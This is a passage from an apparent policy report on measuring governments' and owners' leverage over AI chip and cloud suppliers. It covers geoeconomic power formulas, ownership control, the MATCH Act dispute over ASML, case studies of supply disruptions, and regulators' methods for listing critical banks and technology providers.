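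Their main example is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States can both read SWIFT's traffic and exclude banks from it, but only if its European allies agree, because SWIFT is based near Brussels. On the internet, the United States can require its own companies to hand over data without its allies' agreement, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off another country.

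These cases illustrate the theory's two conditions. A government needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can use it. Where several countries share the hubs, their governments have to act together.

Capturing TSMC or a cloud provider would produce both effects. The controller of either could choose whom to serve. The controller of TSMC could also study the designs of most leading accelerators, and the controller of a cloud provider could see how much computing power each AI developer uses. A compute regulator would want some of the same information, so a firm that is useful for oversight is often dangerous if captured.

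Farrell and Newman identify hubs by their number of connections. This method works for SWIFT but less well for ASML, which has few customers but has power over them because they lack alternatives.

### A formula for leverage

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure what a buyer would lose if a country or coalition withheld everything it controls. That loss is the most the coalition can demand, because beyond it the buyer would do better to refuse. They call the result geoeconomic power. For one type of input,

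power = β ÷ (1 − β) × q ÷ (1 − ς) × ln[1 − m + m × (1 − ω)^((ς − 1) ÷ (σ − 1))],

where

- q is the share of the buyer's spending that goes on this type of input
- m is the share of that spending that goes abroad
- ω is the coalition's share of the foreign supply
- σ is how easily one foreign source replaces another, with higher values meaning easier replacement
- ς is the same for replacing foreign sources with domestic ones
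- β is the share of revenue that goes on inputs, which they set at 0.8.

If the buyer has no domestic source, m is 1 and ς drops out. The calculation then has three steps. Losing the coalition's supplies multiplies the effective price of the input by

(1 ÷ (1 − ω))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)).

The logarithm of this number times q gives the rise in the buyer's total input costs. Inputs cost 80 per cent of revenue and profit is the other 20, so each 1 per cent rise in input costs cuts profit by about 4 per cent.

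The table shows the case of a buyer that spends 2 per cent of its budget on an imported input. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. The table uses 6 and rounds 1.78 to 2 to keep the sums simple.

| Coalition's share | Price multiple, σ = 6 | Price multiple, σ = 2 | Profit lost, σ = 6 | Profit lost, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
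| 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 85% | 1.5 | 7 | 3% | 14% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 10 | 4% | 17% |
| 95% | 1.8 | 20 | 5% | 21% |
| 99% | 2.5 | 100 | 7% | 31% |

Power rises steeply near full control because the formula depends on the logarithm of the share of supply left outside the coalition. Raising the coalition's share from 90 to 99 per cent adds as much power as raising it from zero to 90 per cent, because each increase cuts the outside share to a tenth of what it was.

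*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), by the same economists, states that a target has almost no viable alternatives when a coalition's share is 95 per cent, but that leverage "dissipates rapidly" at 85. By their formula, however, a coalition whose share falls from 95 to 85 per cent still keeps about 63 per cent of its power over a buyer with no domestic source.

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American-led coalition supplied 94 per cent of Russia's imported financial services before 2014 but 84 per cent by 2021, and that its financial power over Russia roughly halved. The lower share alone would have reduced that power by only 35 to 40 per cent, so the rest of the drop presumably came from Russia spending less on foreign finance. They warn that these data are very noisy.

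Applied to chips, the formula has several weaknesses:

- It gives every sole supplier infinite power, so it can't rank ASML against Carl Zeiss SMT. Clayton and colleagues avoid this by assuming that ω is below 1.
- It gives buyers time to rearrange their purchases, so it describes the medium run. A designer cut off from memory this month is in a worse position.
- It leaves out dependence that passes through countries outside the coalition, such as the Chinese parts in Vietnamese exports.
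- It is extremely sensitive to σ for cheap inputs. Suppose gallium makes up a thousandth of a chipmaker's costs and one country controls 99 per cent of the supply. The chipmaker loses 2 per cent of its profit if σ is 2, and 17 per cent if σ is 1.1. Trade statistics can't settle which is right.

The formula improves on the HHI, which Albert Hirschman devised in 1945 to measure the power of nations rather than firms. The HHI ignores both substitutes and domestic supply. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton and colleagues also trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across different relationships. A government that could withhold chips, design software and cloud services together would have more leverage than a list of separate firms suggests.

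### Ownership as control

Part of the finance that Russia moved went to Cyprus, which belongs to the American-led coalition in these calculations. Clayton and colleagues note that the European Union was worried about Russian control of Cypriot financial institutions. A supplier can be controlled from a country other than the one where it is based, and tracing its shareholders is one way to find out who controls it.

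Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, did this for 43,060 transnational corporations, using the Orbis database from which Köse and colleagues later took their list of chip firms. They followed chains of shareholdings in both directions and gave each shareholder i a score,

c(i) = Σ C(i, j) × (v(j) + c(j)), summed over all firms j,

where v(j) is the revenue of firm j, and C(i, j) is the part of the control over j that i's shares provide. The equation has the same form as Katz centrality, with shareholdings as edges. The researchers also had to correct for firms that own parts of each other, because circular holdings would otherwise count the same revenue repeatedly.

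"The Network of Global Corporate Control" tests three rules for translating shares into control, because the results depend on which is used. Under the linear rule, 30 per cent of the shares give 30 per cent of the control. Under the threshold rule, a holding of more than half the shares gives full control, and any smaller holding gives none. The third rule gives a shareholder more control if the other holdings are small. In the paper's results, 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the combined value of the transnational corporations studied, and a tightly connected group of 147 held nearly 40 per cent. About three quarters of the 147 were financial firms.

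That last result is the main reason for caution. Fund managers and banks hold many of their shares for clients. They can often vote those shares, but a manager with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to tell a foundry which designer to serve first. The 147 also compete with each other, and owning parts of the same companies doesn't mean they act together.

Voting power can differ from share ownership, too. The founders of Google's parent company have long held more than half of its votes with well under a fifth of its shares. Courts can also take votes away from owners, as a Dutch court did in 2025 to the Chinese parent of the chipmaker Nexperia.

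Carl Zeiss SMT shows how much the choice of rule matters for an AI supplier. ASML owns 24.9 per cent of it, the optics group Carl Zeiss owns the rest, and a German foundation owns Carl Zeiss. The linear rule gives ASML about a quarter of the control over the world's EUV optics, while the threshold rule gives it none. Neither rule accounts for the great deal of influence ASML must have as the only company that can use those optics.

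A similar calculation for AI suppliers would need to count votes instead of shares and computing power instead of revenue. It would also need data on who owns private firms and on special rights, such as vetoes and options to buy more shares. It should include investments among AI firms only where they carry such rights. Fund managers should probably form a separate class.

The US government's stake in Intel, which makes its own chips and is trying to become a foundry for others, shows why special rights matter. Under terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government invested $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already promised, for 9.9 per cent of the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.

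The government has no control over Intel under the threshold rule and a tenth of the control under the linear rule. It has more under the third rule, because Intel's other shareholders are also small, but the voting agreement removes most of that control. The option, which would not appear in a table of shareholdings, gives Intel's board a reason to keep the factories. The government's influence also predates the shares. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

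### American law and a Dutch machine

Customs data record an EUV machine shipped to TSMC as a Dutch export to Taiwan. The United States doesn't appear, though American policy has largely determined where ASML can sell. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) says that American rules have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, while TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* attributes the ban to the Netherlands. The Dutch government issues the export licences, but it withheld the one for China under American pressure. A trade graph would show the missing edge to China but not that pressure.

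The United States can also claim authority over ASML's machines directly. Its export law covers foreign-made goods in two main cases. The first is when controlled American parts exceed a set share of a product's value, normally 25 per cent. The second falls under the *direct product* rule, which covers certain goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. ASML's machines contain American parts because ASML builds parts of its light sources in San Diego, at Cymer, which it bought in 2013. In a graph with one node per firm, Cymer is part of ASML, so the graph doesn't show this American connection.

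The *MATCH Act*, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would extend this reach (US House of Representatives, 2026).

1. Within 60 days of enactment, officials list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" can't match in volume and capability. The bill calls this "identifying chokepoints", and it is essentially a test of substitutability.
2. American diplomats ask allied governments to stop exporting this equipment to those countries, with some exceptions for existing foreign-owned factories.
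3. If an ally hasn't complied after 150 days, or 240 with a waiver, the United States applies the controls itself. It can do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the use of their American components.
4. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the United States can lift its own.

For this purpose the bill lowers the content threshold from 25 per cent to anything above zero. It also covers any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American tools, which must include almost every modern machine. In graph terms, the bill applies when a path leads from an American supplier to the finished product, and Congress decides how much American content the path must carry. A sufficiently detailed graph could show the paths, but it couldn't predict the threshold.

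The bill would also block servicing at listed Chinese facilities, including remote software updates, so it would affect machines that ASML has already sold. Its main new target is immersion lithography, an older technique that prints chips by shining deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. ASML can still sell some immersion machines to China but needs a licence for the more advanced ones, according to van Gerven (2026) in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

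Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, which helps explain why the bill seeks to align several countries. If ASML had 90 per cent of the foreign supply and σ were 2, losing ASML alone would multiply China's effective price by ten. Losing Nikon too would leave China with only its own machines.

A House committee approved the bill on 22 April, but it had not become law by early December 2026. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later, narrower version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. The bill could pass in December as part of the annual defence bill, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

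The Dutch government strongly opposes the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. Its trade minister told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely reckless and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

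This dispute exposes an assumption in the power formula. Clayton and colleagues count the Netherlands in the American-led coalition, along with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. That is partly right, because the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026. But *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the minister who signed the pact was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act in the same week.

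The American share of the supply of EUV machines is zero if only American exports count, but 100 per cent if the Netherlands cooperates or if ASML obeys American law against the Dutch government's wishes. According to *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), pressing a firm can work better than pressing its government because the firm takes less account of how its compliance affects the rest of its country.

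Whether American control of ASML counts as capture depends on whom the regulator serves. An American agency would see that control as a useful tool, while an international body might see it as a way for one member state to use a shared supplier against the others.

### What a graph can measure

To measure leverage, the analyst can adapt the simulations from the previous section by cutting a supplier's deliveries to one buyer, rather than closing the supplier, and recording that buyer's loss. In the ten-firm example, whoever controls memory maker 1 can take away 60 per cent of designer 1's output and all of designer 2's. Memory maker 2 has leverage over designer 1 only. This method gives a score for each pair of firms, which suits the study of capture better than one score per supplier. To measure a coalition's leverage, the analyst cuts deliveries from all its members at once, then repeats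 the calculation without the members whose participation is doubtful.

| Part of capture | What a graph can supply | What needs legal or political judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Denying supply | Each buyer's loss and remaining alternatives | Whether the controller would accept the lost sales and retaliation |
| Gathering information | Which buyers deal with the supplier | What the supplier records, and who can legally demand it |
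| Ownership | Chains of votes | Side agreements, vetoes, whether owners act together |
| Legal reach | Paths from a country's components to a product | Thresholds, exemptions, enforcement |
| Coalitions | The members' combined share | Which governments would join, and for how long |

Past behaviour is a poor guide to the right-hand column, because no one has to carry out a threat that works. If a cloud provider quietly drops a customer to please a government, trade data will show an ordinary change of supplier. Clayton and colleagues have used language models to look for such cases in companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. They found that Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. This method can detect threats that no government has carried out, but only when executives or analysts discuss them.

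## Comparing the measures with real supply disruptions

When a supplier stops delivering, it usually leaves a trace in the data, though a successful threat may not. The table lists seven interruptions since 2019 that affected chips or cloud computing. A useful measure should have given some idea beforehand of which would do serious damage.

| Event | Share of supply beforehand | What stopped | What filled the gap |
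|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's controls on exports to South Korea, July 2019 | 44–94% of Korean imports of three materials | No reported halt at chip plants | Export licences, Korean producers |
| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | No major halt; prices soared | Stocks, Chinese and Korean neon |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Most leading-edge chips | Some production, for hours or days | TSMC's own restart |
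| Spruce Pine quartz, September 2024 | An estimated 70–90% of high-purity quartz | Mining, for about two weeks | Stocks |
| Nexperia, October 2025 | 5% of one car-chip market, by revenue | Car plants, for days or weeks | Stocks, export exemptions |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | About 30% of the cloud market | Many services in one region, for 14.5 hours | Amazon's own repair |
| Qatari helium, 2026 | 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports | Chip losses unclear | American helium |

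### Nexperia's two-cent chips

Nexperia is a Dutch firm with a Chinese parent. It makes single transistors and diodes, the simplest kind of chip. It sells more than 100 billion a year at about two cents each, based on its 2025 revenue of $2.04 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, and a court in Amsterdam soon suspended the company's chief executive and took away its parent's voting control. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China for packaging. About 70 per cent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).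 A graph with Nexperia as a single Dutch node would not have shown that plant.

Honda halved output at its Ontario factory, then shut the factory and planned to restart at half capacity on 6 November, according to Caixin Global's *China-Netherlands Tussle Over Nexperia Threatens Global Auto Supply Chain* (2025). Transport Topics reports that the European carmakers' lobby warned on 29 October of stoppages within days. The shortage eased when China began to exempt civilian shipments in November. Honda estimated that month that the shortage would cost it about ¥150 billion (nearly $1 billion), which is almost half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

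Nexperia's market share would have been a confusing warning sign. S&P Global (2025) puts it at about 5 per cent of the revenue from simple chips for cars, and much higher by number of chips. Wetzel (2025), in *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot*, puts it at 40 per cent of "the global market". Nexperia adds 25 points to an HHI if its share is 5 per cent and 1,600 if it is 40 per cent.

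Centrality would probably have done little better. Nexperia would have a high degree in a complete graph because it has thousands of customers, but many carmakers receive its chips inside parts that other firms make. Reversed PageRank would divide each carmaker's score among hundreds of suppliers, leaving Nexperia with a tiny fraction from each.

Even substitutability could have misled an analyst, since several other firms make very similar chips. The difficulty was the time needed to approve them. Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) reports that Volkswagen and Bosch might need months to switch, while factories could start to stop within one month. A rough formula for this is

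weeks of lost production = the shorter of the outage and the time to switch − weeks of stock,

or zero if the stock lasts longer. Suppose a carmaker has four weeks of chips and needs twenty weeks to switch. A six-week outage costs it two weeks of production, and an outage of half a year costs it sixteen.

Spare capacity at other firms also matters, and it changes over time. *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" by November 2026 because suppliers were moving capacity to AI data centres. A carmaker would probably have had more trouble finding replacement chips then than a year earlier.

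### Large market shares and small losses

In the Korean, Ukrainian and American cases, by contrast, a very large share of supply was at risk, but chipmakers lost little or no production.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chip and display materials to South Korea. According to Korean trade figures for early 2019, Japan supplied 94 per cent of the country's imports of fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its photoresist and 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. In 2018, South Korea bought about $67 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride and exported some $127 billion of chips. Weighting that supply link by dollars would have made it look almost negligible, while weighting it by input share would have suggested that losing the supply would be disastrous.

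Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported a production halt, but the reasons differ by material. Buyers replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride as Korean firms expanded their own output, and imports from Japan fell by about three quarters between 2019 and 2020. Photoresist kept arriving largely because Japan began approving shipments in August 2019, so the chipmakers' continued production does not show much about whether they could have managed without Japanese photoresist.

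Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers that print all but the finest chip patterns. Two Ukrainian firms, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half of the chip industry's neon and stopped work after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Prices rose several-fold, yet no large chipmaker reported a serious loss of output. The industry had responded to an earlier price spike, after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, by holding stocks, recycling the gas and finding other sources. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it was already getting about 40 per cent of its neon from within South Korea.

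A measure that flagged Ukrainian neon would pass a test based on price volatility, like the one for TradeRisk, but fail one based on lost chip production. A simulation without inventories, such as ESRI, would have predicted that output from those lasers would fall by about half.

In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Mines there produce most of the high-purity quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. Sibelco, the larger of the two mining companies, stopped production on 26 September and had resumed by 10 October. Crucible makers reportedly had months of stock, so the formula gives a loss of zero. It would give a large loss for a mine that stayed closed for a year.

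The magnitude 7.2 earthquake that hit Taiwan on 3 April 2024 tested TSMC, a supplier that nearly every measure ranks near the top. TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours, and none of its EUV machines were damaged. It later put the loss at about NT$3 billion, roughly 0.1 per cent of that year's revenue. This quick recovery is a reason to lower h(s), the yearly chance of a long outage at TSMC, in the expected-loss formula h(s) × L(s), but it doesn't help estimate L(s), the compute that the world would lose in such an outage.

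### Helium in 2026

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that the war in Iran has cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium supply and that other unreactive gases would cost far more.

Taiwan was much more exposed than that world share suggests. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent in 2021. Those shares alone imply an HHI of at least about 7,700 for these imports in 2025 and 2,100 in 2021, so an analyst using data a few years old would have missed most of the exposure.

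TradeRisk could have missed it even with current data, because Qatar has long scored well on the World Bank's stability index. With a stability score of 80, Qatar's edge to Taiwan gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18. An exporter with a score of 25 that supplied a quarter of Taiwan's imports would get slightly more. The trouble came from a war that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which is neither a supplier nor a node in the network.

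China then banned helium exports on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*), so a ranking from 2025 would have identified the wrong country as their main supplier. At the end of the month, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) warned that buyers had replaced one dominant supplier with another. In October the US government added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

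It is still unclear how much the shortage has hurt chipmakers. Broadcom's shipments of Google's accelerators rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, which would be surprising if the shortage had badly hurt leading-edge production. But a chip takes months to make, and stockpiles could have delayed the effect, so this case is not yet evidence for or against any measure of damage.

### A fault inside Amazon's cloud

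Amazon's outage of 19–20 October 2025 began when the address list entry for DynamoDB in the company's Northern Virginia region went blank. DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of an automatic program were updating the list at the same time. One was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses.

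Engineers restored the list in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. It jammed when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. Most attempts to start new machines failed for hours afterwards, and the whole disruption lasted 14.5 hours.

Reuters' *Amazon cloud outage* (2025) calls the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage the largest internet disruption since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that it affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Claims Journal's *CyberCube Puts Insured Loss Estimate From AWS Outage Around $40M* (2025) reports that the firm's estimate of insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million, about a fifteenfold difference.

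Market share and number of customers would both have put Amazon on a watch list, but neither would have identified the DynamoDB database or the Virginia region, which is one of 38. To find those, an analyst would need a graph of Amazon's internal services. Counting the services that rely on each one would probably have put DynamoDB near the top. The graph would also need to include unexpected dependencies, such as the defect that made Amazon's data-analysis service check identities through Virginia, which left some customers in every region unable to run queries.

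The outage was a poor test of what losing a cloud provider would do to AI. Machines that were already running kept running, so a training run that needed no other Amazon service could have continued. Even if every Amazon machine had stopped for 14.5 hours, and Amazon owned 30 per cent of the world's compute, the loss would have been only about 0.05 per cent of a year's computing worldwide.

### What happened to customers after 42 disasters

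Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, looked for the average effect of supplier disruptions on customers, which individual cases can't show. They studied 41 major American disasters, mostly hurricanes, between 1978 and 2013. Supplier links came from company reports, since listed American firms must name any customer that provides more than 10 per cent of their sales. They then compared the sales growth of firms whose supplier had its headquarters in a disaster area with that of other firms, leaving out supplier-customer pairs less than 300 miles apart so that the same disaster would not hit both.

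Suppliers' sales growth fell by about 4 percentage points, and their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points. The suppliers in the sample accounted for about 2.5 per cent of their customers' costs. If losses had passed on in proportion to cost, as in the linear production function, customers' sales growth would have fallen by about 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 points. The actual fall was twenty to thirty times as large.

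Most of the effect came from suppliers of *specific* inputs, meaning inputs that buyers would find hard to get elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified these suppliers in three ways. The table shows the change in customers' sales growth, in percentage points.

| Sign of a specific supplier | Specific supplier hit | Other supplier hit |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sells goods without a standard market price | −5.0 | −0.2 |
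| High research spending | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Many patents | −3.9 | −2.0 |

The gap is very large in the first row and only about twofold in the other two, but all three are in the same direction. Disasters did not reduce the specific suppliers' own sales any more than those of other suppliers. This is the best evidence in the field that substitutability matters more than how much a customer pays a supplier. It also suggests that patents and research budgets could help a regulator find suppliers to examine more closely.

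The customers' losses were largest three to four quarters after the disaster, so a regulator who checked for damage after a month would have seen very little. When a disaster hit one supplier, sales growth at the customer's other suppliers fell by 3.8 percentage points, nearly as much as at the firm in the disaster area. ESRI leaves out this effect, in which a shortage from one supplier reduces the customer's orders from others, and the omission may matter a lot.

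The sample over-represents suppliers that depend heavily on one customer, and firms do not always make things at their headquarters. Barrot and Sauvagnat found similar results with a second set of links that was not limited to listed firms.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of a single disaster much further through the network. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 devastated four Japanese prefectures that produced 4.6 per cent of the country's output. Using a credit agency's records on about half of all Japanese firms, they compared the following year's sales growth among firms at different distances from the disaster in the network.

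- Customers of firms in the area: −3.8 points
- Customers of those customers: −2.8 points
- Suppliers of firms in the area: −3.1 points
- Suppliers of those suppliers: −2.1 points

Firms further away had smaller losses. In the researchers' model, the disaster cut Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the area and the rest of the country, it would have cut growth by 0.21 points, so more than half of the damage spread through those links.

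These results support measures that look beyond direct customers. They also suggest a value of α for Katz centrality, since losses at one step were 2.8 ÷ 3.8 = 0.74 times those at the step before. But 0.74 is an average over all kinds of Japanese firms, and with that α the foundry and memory maker 1 still tie for first in the ten-firm example.

Estimates of how easily firms could replace inputs after the same earthquake differ. Carvalho and colleagues found that inputs from different suppliers were weakly substitutable over the year. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* cites a study by Boehm and colleagues that found almost no substitution between imported and domestic inputs at Japanese companies' American branches. Boehm and colleagues focused on the months right after the earthquake, which may explain much of the difference, since buyers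 have more options after a year than after a month.

The same simulation of the car industry is one of the few studies to compare centrality with substitutability directly. The number of customers alone identified 18 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage, and betweenness and PageRank added nothing to that count. When a supplier failed, 30 per cent of its customers failed too if its products were among the hardest to replace, compared with 4 per cent if they were among the easiest. Network position predicted very well which firms a regional shock would reach (a correlation of 0.91 with the simulated result), but it was much worse at predicting which suppliers would cause the most damage. The researchers wrote the replacement rule into the model, so the result partly follows from that assumption, but it fits what Barrot and Sauvagnat found in real sales.

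*Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) cites a study of India during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which firms cut output when restrictions hit their suppliers and they could not find replacements. That agrees with the American results, but the study also found that production was more robust where inputs were more specialised. Perhaps firms take better care of suppliers they know they can't replace. If so, the dangerous suppliers are the ones that customers haven't realised they can't replace, as seems to have happened with Nexperia.

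### Counting the cases

Substitutability, if it includes stocks and the time to switch, best fits four of the seven events: Nexperia, neon, quartz and, for hydrogen fluoride only, the Korean case. Market share understated the danger from Nexperia, at least when measured by revenue, and overstated the danger in the other three. Amazon's outage supports market share and degree about equally. The Taiwan earthquake doesn't separate the measures, and the helium shortage is unresolved. Betweenness and PageRank would not clearly have added anything to a count of customers in any of the seven events. Köse and colleagues' finding that centrality fell in most regions during the 2021–22 chip shortage doesn't support using centrality either.

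Four out of five is weak evidence, because a fair coin gives at least four heads in five tosses 19 per cent of the time. Hindsight weakens it further, since anyone who explains these events now knows how long each outage lasted and how much stock buyers had. In early October 2025, few carmakers could have said how many weeks of Nexperia chips their suppliers had in stock.

The list also includes only well-known cases. Nexperia is on it because it stopped car factories, and Spruce Pine because journalists feared it would stop chip factories. Many small suppliers must fail each year without press coverage, and some of them would have ranked high on at least one measure. To count false alarms fairly, researchers would have to publish a ranking first and then record every outage for several years, at firms both on and off that ranking.

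A high score can be right even when a supply scare does little harm, because stocks and emergency measures can hide a dependence for years without removing it. A high score for Ukrainian neon means that losing it would be serious if nobody had prepared, and chipmakers had prepared because of the 2014 conflict there. Japanese photoresist makers could also deserve a high score, even though Japan kept approving their exports.

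There is hardly any evidence from real disruptions for the suppliers at the top of most lists. No event has taken TSMC or ASML out of production for even a month. The American and Japanese studies measured the effects on ordinary firms of losing one supplier among many, usually for a short time, so their averages may be a poor guide to the effects of losing a foundry with no real substitute.

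## Turning measures into a watch list

A regulator has to decide whether to watch ASML or TSMC before either one fails. Financial regulators have the same difficulty with the largest banks, which seldom fail, but they have published a list of the most important ones since 2011. More recently the EU drew up a similar list of the technology companies that its banks and insurers depend on.

### How regulators choose banks

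Each November the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, names the global systemically important banks. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The list of 25 November 2026 has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only two changed tier, according to 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. The list of Hungary's riskiest firms by ESRI changed much faster.

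The scoring method appears in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for bank supervision. It measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so it uses only L(s) from the expected-loss formula h(s) × L(s).

| Category | Weight | What supervisors add up |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures, roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised |
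| Cross-border activity | 20% | Claims and debts outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued |
| Substitutability | 20% | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | 20% | Private derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities for trading or sale |

For each item, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, so a 3 per cent share gives 300 points. They average the items within each category, giving underwriting and trading volume half the weight of the other two items in their category, and then average the five category scores. A bank that scores above 130 goes on the list, and each further 100 points puts it in a higher tier with a larger capital requirement.

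The Basel Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found in 2013 that this category was affecting the results more than intended. In an example from its 2019 version, an imaginary bank holds a fifth of all the assets that banks keep for clients, which helps give it 837 points for substitutability. The cap reduces this to 500, so the bank's overall score is 283 instead of 350. That puts it one tier lower, with a capital surcharge of 1.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

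This cap would be a serious mistake in a method for chip suppliers. Suppose one bank held all the world's client assets and did nothing else. It would score 667 without the cap but only 500 ÷ 5 = 100 with it, which is too low for the list. Carl Zeiss SMT is much like this bank, with modest sales and a single service that nobody else can provide. The committee plans to look for another way to measure substitutability so that it can remove the cap.

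Two measures of network strength, a bank's lending to other financial firms and its borrowing from them, make up only about 13 per cent of the score. Supervisors need each bank's totals, but not a map of which bank lends to which. The method uses neither betweenness nor PageRank. In the 2019 version, the committee says it avoided simulations of systemic risk because it considered them too new and possibly unreliable.

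Supervisors can add a bank that scores below 130 to the list or move one between tiers, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can verify. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger case to raise it. An international compute regulator would need a similar rule, since governments will be tempted to protect their own companies and burden foreign ones.

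### How the EU chooses technology providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to European finance since January 2025. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology providers as critical. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical tests, and a provider has to pass all of them:

- It supports important functions at 10 per cent or more of the financial firms of some type, such as insurers, and those firms hold at least 10 per cent of that type's assets.
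- Its customers include banks that matter to the whole system (one global bank is enough) and other systemically important firms, such as a clearing house.
- For at least 10 per cent of the firms of some type, either no other provider has the capacity to take over or moving to one would be very difficult.

Officials then assess how much harm an interruption at each provider that passes would cause, whether the affected firms depend on one another, and whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors for many important services.

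The data come from registers of technology contracts that every financial firm must keep. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities collected the registers, assessed the providers and gave those they judged critical a chance to respond. The authorities designated 19 providers on 18 November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

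No specialist AI developer is among the 19. Officials said at a conference on 2 December 2026 that such developers would probably qualify in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). An overseer can demand information from the firms already designated, inspect them, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, fine them. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the overseer's control over American cloud companies could still be limited, although the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.

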